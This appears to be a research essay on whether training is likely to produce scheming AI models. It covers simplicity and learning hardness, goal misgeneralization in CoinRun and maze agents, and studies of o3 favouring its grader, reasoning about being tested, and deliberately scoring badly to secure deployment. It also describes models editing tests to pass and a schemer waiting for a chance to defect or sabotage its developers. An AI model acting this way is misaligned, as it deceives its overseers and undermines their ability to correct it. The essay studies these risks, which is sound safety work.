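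Carlsmith guesses that the stages of training matter, and thinks scheming is more likely if they do. When he compares only finished models, he expects the extra reasoning that schemers do to count against them. The most likely way to get a schemer is therefore for training to produce a schemer's goal early and then fail to replace it. Hardness is a reason to think that the stages matter. So someone who accepts this reasoning might become slightly more worried about schemers after learning about hardness, even though hardness undermines one argument for expecting them.

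### Spare parameters and large numbers of goals

Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could affect training. It could help a model earn reward, or training could favour it regardless of reward. The argument from spare parameters is of the first kind. It requires only that training benefit from a somewhat shorter encoding of a goal, not that it find the shortest one, so theorems about how hard it is to find the shortest program have little bearing on it. Its weakness is that the saving is tiny, although Carlsmith mentions that a saving might matter more early in training, when fewer of the model's parameters do anything useful.

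The hardness of learning doesn't weaken the counting argument much either. If a huge number of goals would motivate scheming, training can produce a schemer without finding any particular one.

Hardness may even weaken one reply to the counting argument. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of possible goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio. He cites an informal estimate that a training run for a model with more than a trillion parameters might include over a million steps. He assumes there is some reason for training to use those 100 steps, such as avoiding a schemer's extra reasoning.

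But a step can halve the set of goals only if the gradient differs from one goal to another. When a network is trained on a parity with many relevant bits, the gradient is almost the same whichever bits matter, so each step provides far less than one bit of information. If two goals lead to exactly the same behaviour in training, the gradient of the reward does not distinguish between them. Carlsmith's reply therefore works only if the difference between schemers and other models affects the reward enough for training to detect it.

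Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests an argument for simplicity based on how training proceeds. A single goal that applies in every context might have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations than a narrower motive. The hardness of learning doesn't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on which goal has the shortest description. But the argument favours models that seek reward for its own sake as much as it favours schemers.

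### Fitting the data and choosing among the fits

The theorems about pseudorandom functions show that no efficient learner can predict new labels noticeably better than chance. The argument about schemers assumes that learning has already succeeded. An aligned model and a schemer have both learned which answers earn reward, and they give the same answers. A theorem about how predictable those answers are must apply to both models or to neither, so we can't use it to determine which one training will produce.

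The theorems about finding short programs are more relevant, because they concern the choice among rules that fit. They show that a learner can predict perfectly without finding the shortest rule, but not which rule it will find instead. When the examples of a noiseless parity leave some bits undetermined, a simple method is to set those bits to 0 and solve for the rest. The result need not be the shortest rule that fits, and another method might choose differently and predict just as well.

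*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that schemers, reward-seekers and models with a patchwork of motives would all cheat in training whenever cheating increased their reward, so we can't tell which kind a model is by seeing it cheat. The three kinds could still act very differently after release. Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for whatever decides between motives that do equally well in training. These might include description length, the model's starting point and the order in which it learns things.

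### Concepts first, goals later

The hardest learning may be over before training starts selecting a goal. According to Carlsmith, a model that already understands honesty might need only a pointer to the concept to pursue it.

Learning theory gives some support to this division of labour, since parities become much easier to learn when training supplies the intermediate steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that the gap between learning with and without these steps is exponential. The comparison with goals is loose, because a concept learned from text is not a labelled intermediate step. Still, in both cases the learner combines or selects things it already has instead of having to discover everything at once.

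Carlsmith estimates that the choice of pointer involves a difference of at most about 50 bits. Blind search can find a k-bit string in at most 2^k trials, which for 50 bits is about 1.1 quadrillion. A machine that would need eleven trillion years to try every 128-bit key could try every 50-bit string in about a millisecond. The theorems also concern keys that grow without limit, so they don't imply that any particular 50-bit choice is hard.

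This comparison is an inference from Carlsmith's estimate, so it shares his assumption that a model's goal is stored in one place. If the goal is instead spread across thousands of habits, two models with different goals could differ by far more than 50 bits.

### Is a 50-bit search really within reach?

A search can be much easier than breaking a cipher and still be too hard for training. Suppose a training run makes a million updates, each using 1,000 attempts at a task. If every attempt tested a different goal, the run would test a billion goals, which is less than a millionth of the 2^50 goals that 50 bits can specify. A blind search for one particular 50-bit goal would therefore almost certainly fail.

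In practice, training can fail with much smaller searches. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce a film quotation, rewarding them only for the whole quotation. One model, which produced the quotation in about 3.5 per cent of its attempts before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned, though a longer run might have succeeded. One success in 200 attempts corresponds to a search of fewer than 8 bits.

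Clay and colleagues also tried giving outputs more reward the fewer edits they needed to match the quotation. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first, if the rewards are detailed and accurate enough. This suggests that the number of bits matters less than whether a partly correct attempt gets any reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same obstacle in a maze-like puzzle. A small language model had to find the right route in a graph with ten branches, each ten points long. It never succeeded, so it earned no reward and learned nothing under any of four training methods, including three designed to cope with scarce rewards. But when half of the training puzzles had only five branches, each five points long, the model learned to solve the larger ones too, with no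 change to the training algorithm.

Partial credit can also help a model reach the point where an all-or-nothing reward starts to work. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that couldn't solve a family of programming problems first earned credit for each test its programs passed. It still fully solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems. After the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model suddenly learned the strategy it needed.

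These experiments concern behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. When they do, trials can't distinguish them, whether the goals differ by one bit or 50. Counting trials is useful only for differences that affect the reward. For other differences, the outcome depends on which goal training reaches first and on biases unrelated to reward.

### A shorter goal and an easier one

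Training may find a goal with a longer description more easily than one with a shorter description. In an invented example, goal A has the shorter description, but the model earns no reward until it has the whole goal right. Goal B has the longer description, but the model can acquire it in six stages, each of which earns some reward. The model earns the same reward once it has fully acquired either goal.

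| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| When reward arrives | Only when all 40 bits are right | After each correct group of 10 bits |
| Largest number of trials | 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion | 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 |

The universal prior favours Goal A by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, but search favours Goal B by a factor of about 1.8 × 10^8. A run of a billion trials would certainly find Goal B, but fewer than one in a thousand such runs would find Goal A.

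Real networks show a similar reversal, in which the function that takes more bits to specify is faster to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares two functions of d inputs, where each input is 1 or −1. One is the product of four hidden inputs, z₁z₂z₃z₄. The other is the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. With 100 inputs, identifying the four in the product takes about 22 bits. The staircase takes about 27, because the order of its inputs also matters. But ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs about d steps to learn the staircase and about d³ to learn the product, which is roughly 100 steps against a million when d is 100.

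The difference comes from what Abbe and colleagues call the leap, which is the largest number of new inputs the network must identify at once. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the product a leap of 4. They conjecture that a leap of k generally takes about d^(k−1) steps, or d steps if k is 1. They prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, under some technical conditions on training. In an experiment with 100 inputs, the error stayed level until the network identified the next group of inputs, then dropped.

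These two functions give different labels, so unlike Goals A and B, they aren't rival explanations of the same data. They show only that the longer of two descriptions can be much easier to learn.

Either goal in the invented example could be the schemer's. Suppose the developers intend Goal B, and users separately reward accuracy, politeness and four other parts of it. Goal A could be a simple long-term ambition that improves the score only once the model has also worked out why it should behave well. In that case, search favours the aligned goal. But the intended goal could instead be the one that brings no reward until it is complete, while a long-term ambition develops from useful habits such as curiosity and gathering resources. Search would then favour the schemer's goal. Considering hardness changes the criterion from how short a goal is to how easily training can reach it, but doesn't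 show whether aligned goals or schemers' goals are easier to reach.

The number of possible schemers can also change the result. The example assumes only one 40-bit string works as Goal A. In Hubinger's illustration, any string that starts with the right ten bits produces a schemer, so blind search is likely to find one before it completes Goal B. The counting argument can therefore hold even if no partial version of scheming earns reward.

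But this depends on the part that all schemers share taking ten bits. That part has to include whatever makes a long-term goal lead to good behaviour in training. If it takes 13 bits, blind search needs about 8,000 trials on average, more than the maximum for Goal B. At 30 bits, it needs about a billion. Carlsmith makes a similar point without numbers. Any schemer's goal has to extend further into the future than a single episode, the period over which training scores a model's actions. If that extension takes a lot of work, every schemer goal could be further away than some non-schemer goal, however many schemer goals there are.

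### Can training turn a model into a schemer gradually?

Carlsmith examines a story in which training creates schemers because their goals are close to the model's current goal. In this story, the model has come to understand its situation, but pursuing its current goal still earns less than the maximum reward. A long-term goal would give it a reason to pursue reward deliberately, so training gives it one.

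Gradient descent can't jump to the nearest suitable goal, however, because each tiny change has to increase reward. Hubinger treats the step from wanting gold coins in the current episode to wanting them forever as one simple change, but Carlsmith doubts that the gradient would reflect the benefit of that change. A model that cares about a slightly longer period, but still can't escape retraining within it, may have no new reason to behave well. Its reward would then stay the same, and training wouldn't push it to care about a still longer period. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny adjustment to the strength of his synapses seems unlikely to make him care mainly about the distant future.

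Turning this model into a schemer looks like learning a function with a large leap, or like learning Goal A, because a long-term goal, the decision to behave well for its sake, and the habit of watching for an opportunity may be useful only together. This is an analogy, since nobody has measured the leap for any real model's motives.

Carlsmith doesn't think gradual training rules out schemers. A network has so many parameters that there may be gradual paths to scheming that nobody would think of, just as people wrongly doubted that eyes could evolve because they couldn't imagine the gradual steps. The parts of scheming could also develop separately. A model might learn about its own training from text and acquire a long-term curiosity that happens to help with its tasks. If this curiosity then led to a little scheming that raised the reward, training could strengthen the scheming step by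 step. Each part would have improved performance as it developed, as in Goal B.

Such stories require the model to develop a suitably ambitious long-term goal for unrelated reasons, which Carlsmith considers a weakness. Before a model understands its situation, developers can set tasks in which pursuing curiosity or power reduces its reward. A model that isn't yet scheming will pursue them anyway, and training will correct it. But the developers may not think of every goal they need to discourage, and a model that has read a great deal of text may understand its situation almost from the start.

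Other goals may be easier to reach than a schemer's because earlier training has pushed the model towards them. In Carlsmith's example, a model has learned to collect round gold things, and teaching it to want only coins looks at least as easy as teaching it to pursue round gold things over the long term. This advantage grows if the model's goal is a mix of habits, since most of them will concern the current task and redirecting them all towards a distant aim would require many changes at once.

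Carlsmith remains fairly worried, because there are so many possible schemer goals that one of them might still be the nearest. Leap complexity suggests that training is more likely to strengthen a long-term goal the model already has than to give one to a model that has only short-term goals, so the first route should worry us more.

### The cost of extra reasoning

How fast a trained model runs is separate from how hard it is for training to find. For example, a pseudorandom function is quick to compute but infeasible to learn. Conversely, a schemer could be easy for training to find and still take extra time on every task, so the argument that schemers are slow doesn't depend on learning hardness.

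A schemer first has to realise that good behaviour serves its goal, which Carlsmith thinks is probably easy. Checking whether it is safe to stop behaving well could be much harder. He compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep staging fake opportunities. Secretly undermining the developers in the meantime would take still more effort, just as a spy in the Manhattan Project would have found sabotage harder than pretending to be loyal. A schemer can save this effort by behaving perfectly until it has a clear opportunity, but while it waits, it may help its developers make future models safer.

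These extra demands on computation could cause schemers to earn different rewards from other models. Two goals that call for the same answers don't earn exactly the same reward if one leaves less computation for the task. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that motivation could also affect performance. Someone who loves stacking bricks might stack them better for a million years than someone equally able who does it only for the money at the end. But he warns that such differences may be small compared with the effects of incidental details of training, such as when the developers stop or how much space they give a model for its reasoning.

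It may also be easier for training to save time than to shorten a goal. Each unnecessary reasoning step that a model drops leaves a little more computation for its task, so the benefit can build gradually. In the database picture of a model's concepts, changing half of a pointer's digits makes it point to an unrelated concept, so moving to a shorter pointer may bring no benefit until the change is complete. This contrast is speculative and depends on a very simple picture of how models store goals.

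Carlsmith describes how saving time could end scheming. A schemer might store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of working it out again on every task. Training could then fix that conclusion in place and remove the long-term goal that led to it. The model would keep trying to do well but would no longer be waiting for a chance to stop. Conversely, Carlsmith notes that if training strongly favored simple goals, it might produce a model that seeks reward for its own sake and then gradually turn it into a schemer.

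### When part of the intended goal is out of reach

The goals developers intend can be hard to learn too. Suppose developers want a model to write secure programs, and they base their feedback on a long analysis that finds subtle flaws. The model can quickly learn to write tidy code that passes the usual tests. If it can't learn what the remaining flaws have in common, their effect on the reward will look like noise. Training may then give the model the goal "write tidy code that passes the tests" as a proxy for the intended one. This follows from how networks treat rules they can't learn, but only if goals develop the same way predictions do.

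Prakash and Buvanesh observed something similar in a model's behaviour. When they mixed the large puzzles with ones that had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches before answering. It had learned a strategy that suited the easy puzzles, which it solved for about half of the possible reward, but it made no progress on the large ones.

A badly chosen partial reward can draw a model away from a task it could have learned. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a language model a fifth of the full reward for programs that ran without errors but produced a wrong answer. The resulting models often ignored the problem and wrote programs that only printed a fixed string, such as "0". They solved fewer problems than a comparison model. So Goal B's intermediate rewards make that goal easier to find only because each one leads towards the next stage.

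A model that learns a proxy goal need not become a schemer. For example, a model that wants tidy code in the current task has no reason to seek power later. However, its goal earns less than the maximum reward, and Carlsmith's argument about the nearest goal starts from this shortfall. A schemer could earn the missing reward only if it could predict what the developers would reward. If no efficient algorithm can predict their feedback, neither can a schemer, so scheming has no advantage.

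The result could be different if the feedback is too hard to learn from scratch but the model has learned the relevant rule elsewhere, perhaps from a security textbook. A schemer could then apply the rule to earn reward. But an aligned model could apply it too, because it would need only a pointer to a concept it already has. Hardness would favour the schemer only if training could more easily teach the model to use the rule to earn reward than to care about secure programs.

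## Which goal do networks learn when several fit the training data?

If several goals earn the same reward in training, researchers can find out which one an agent has learned by testing it in situations where those goals lead to different actions. The early experiments of this kind used small game-playing agents, which can't know they are being trained, but some recent ones use language models, which often can know this.

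### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

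An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up fairly often, because the coin can lie in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small lead may exist only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Each level also ends at a wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents were heading for the wall or just going right. They made the wall permeable, and the agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change them. Two parts of one agent, trained on the same reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. This is a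 problem for arguments that treat a model's goal as a single thing stored in one place.

"Go right" is shorter than "find the coin and go to it" and probably also easier to learn, so the experiment can't show which property led the agent to learn it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn substitute goals because these use features the network tends to learn, or because the agent achieves them more often than the intended goal.

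A second game fits the latter explanation better, because the unintended goal, "collect keys", is no shorter than the intended one, "open chests". Agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

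### How many levels have to differ?

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

The original study tested no share between zero and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller shares in three maze games. In the first, a mouse has to reach cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. In the corner and chest games, standard training produced the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of the levels separated it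 from the substitute. In the dish game, the figure was about 1 per cent.

Such thresholds make sense if training stops slightly short of the best possible score. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. Training that gets within 1 per cent of the maximum could therefore produce either goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

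They also tried methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For a mouse that runs to the corner, those are levels with the cheese somewhere else, so the mouse gets far more practice on them. In the corner game, agents trained with these methods learned the intended goal even when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. But the methods need some levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the reward in those levels must be correct. With a capable schemer, developers may have no such levels, because it would behave well in every situation it recognised as training.

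### Goals with equally short descriptions

In the dish game, "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are equally simple. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids. In the main version, one grid marked the cheese's position and six marked the dish's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied only the number of dish grids. With a single dish grid, even standard training was fairly robust when levels that separated the goals were rare. Extra dish grids made standard training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. So salience alone can determine which of two equally simple goals an agent learns, although the experiment doesn't show how much salience matters when one goal is simpler than the other.

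Experiments with colours and shapes gave a similar result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour, choosing the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026) used different mazes and objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and found that shape usually mattered more. The descriptions "yellow things" and "lines" are about equally long in any ordinary language, so the difference must come from the networks, the images or the details of training.

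Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with a single goal and some with one goal after another. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even though they had never had to choose between two goals during training.

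Those preferences depended on earlier training. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, it kept the new goal's other feature from gaining much value. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target.

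Suppose the target is 6 and all features are equally salient. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 3 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 3 because it is red, so "red" and "ring" gain only 1.5 each, whereas "ring" would have gained 3 if the first goal had been a black cross. After this training, the red ring has a value of 6, but the red cross has risen to 7.5. By the model's formula, the agent would choose the red cross over the red ring about 82 per cent of the time.

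The universal prior ignores the order of the data, so it cannot account for such effects. They may be modest, however, since a version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well overall. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent once.

### Predicting the choice from description length

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts which feature a network will use from how well each feature compresses the training data. It measures compression with a two-part code like that of Shaw and colleagues, which adds the length of a rule to the length of the labels when encoded using that rule. The rule's length is fixed, while the length of the encoded labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. A short, rough rule therefore compresses the data best when examples are scarce, and a longer,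 more accurate rule does so when there are more examples.

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the intended rule becomes the better choice after about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 11,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right, the intended rule never becomes the better choice. This was the case for the CoinRun agents when the coin was always at the end of the level. The same applies to an aligned model and a schemer that earn exactly the same reward. On this account, more training of the same kind would never change which of the two training favours.

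Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as low or high, and its colour was an unreliable predictor of the answer. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape. In a second version, small watermarks showed which source an image came from. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but only for a network that had memorised many different patterns. The networks relied mainly on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The main difference from the theory was that the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly.

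This is an impressive match, but the "description length" here measures learning speed. For each feature, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which only that feature predicted the label, then added up the network's extra prediction loss before it finished learning. A feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that when several features are available, networks tend to rely on those that are easy to learn on their own. That is evidence of some simplicity bias, but not of a preference for the shortest program.

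The experiment also did not vary the rule's length and learning speed separately. Adding more watermark patterns made the rule longer and increased the number of examples the network needed to learn it. The networks started from random weights, with no pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining would make complex features easier to learn.

### Does a language model follow its grader or its developers?

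In the watermark experiment, more data moved networks away from the intended feature and towards one that predicted the labels better. The same could happen when a language model is trained with a grader, an automated process that scores its answers, because satisfying the grader predicts reward at least as well as doing what the developers want.

A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers want act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents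 swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it would fail if it kept the promise.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
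|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. Its choices among the other three changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to invented documents.

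Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. One model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original model.

The method usually identified the right authority when Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known one. But a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. The o3 results are also limited to a single training run and mostly short tasks.

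Because both versions of o3 had the same pretraining, the increase probably came from reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show why. Pretraining may have supplied the concept of a grader, programming tasks contain many clues about what the tests check, and paying attention to the grader is useful in many tasks. Nobody measured how long a description of either goal would be. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else.

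### Models that reason about being tested

A model's written reasoning might reveal its motive. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how o3's reasoning changed during the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in a test where the model could falsify safety records, reasoning about oversight became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

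In another test, the model learned that a score above some threshold would prevent its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this case, but not when a low score would prevent deployment. Misaligned actions in this test, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7 per cent at the end of this part of training to 10.8 per cent in the released version of o3. This is closer to scheming than anything a CoinRun agent could do, because the model seems to act partly on how its actions will affect its own deployment.

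Results from the test with safety records look better but are harder to interpret. By release, the rate of falsification had fallen from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the rate of reasoning about oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The same doubt applies to training aimed directly at scheming. OpenAI reports that such training cut covert actions in o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warns that models may have become better at recognising tests.

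OpenAI also found that o3's written reasoning often didn't make clear why it took misaligned actions. Researchers can study a model's internal representations instead. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results don't show what the model's ultimate goal is, or whether training favoured the representation because it was simple, useful or already there.

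### When does reward-seeking win?

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, treats some of these causes separately. Suppose a language model reasons about how to get reward in a share p of its attempts and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. If the first approach earns r on average and the second l, the expected reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × l.

Gradient training then increases the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(r − l). For a given gap between r and l, this rate is about 250 times lower when reward-seeking occurs in one attempt in a thousand than when it occurs in half of them. Meanwhile, the task-specific skills improve with practice and may close that gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

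Training on many kinds of task can change which goal a network learns. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks and task-specific skills don't, each new kind of task strengthens reward-seeking. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more kinds of task it took for reward-seeking to win out.

The model thus separates what pretraining supplies (the initial value of p) from how quickly each approach improves and how widely it applies. It doesn't include description length. A reader suggested adding a penalty for skills, so that one general habit could replace many separate ones. This would introduce something like description length. The essay proposes measuring the model's quantities in small language models but reports only simulations.

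Even a well-tested model of training might not predict a system's later motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as evolution. It predicts that the motives of AI systems will also change during deployment, especially if the systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another.

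### An experiment nobody has done

No experiment seems to have independently varied a goal's description length and how easily training can reach it. The dish game comes closest, but it varies only salience and keeps the goals' descriptions equally long.

A direct test would need pairs of goals that earn identical rewards in every training level but different rewards in later ones. In some pairs, the shorter goal would also be the one that the agent can learn in stages. In others, the shorter goal would earn nothing until the agent had learned all of it, as in the invented example of Goals A and B. The researchers would have to choose the language for measuring length in advance and make both goals equally salient. If agents usually learned the shorter goal even when it was harder to learn, that would support the simplicity argument much more strongly than CoinRun does.

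Small agents would still be a poor guide to schemers. A CoinRun agent's reward comes within the level it is playing, and it has no reason to behave well now to get something it wants after training. Testing for goals of that kind requires a model that understands its situation, which in practice means a language model. But during pretraining, a language model reads far more about money or power than about most other things it could pursue. Researchers could reduce this imbalance by using invented documents to teach a model several new concepts, each equally often, and then training it on tasks where pursuing any of them earns the same reward.
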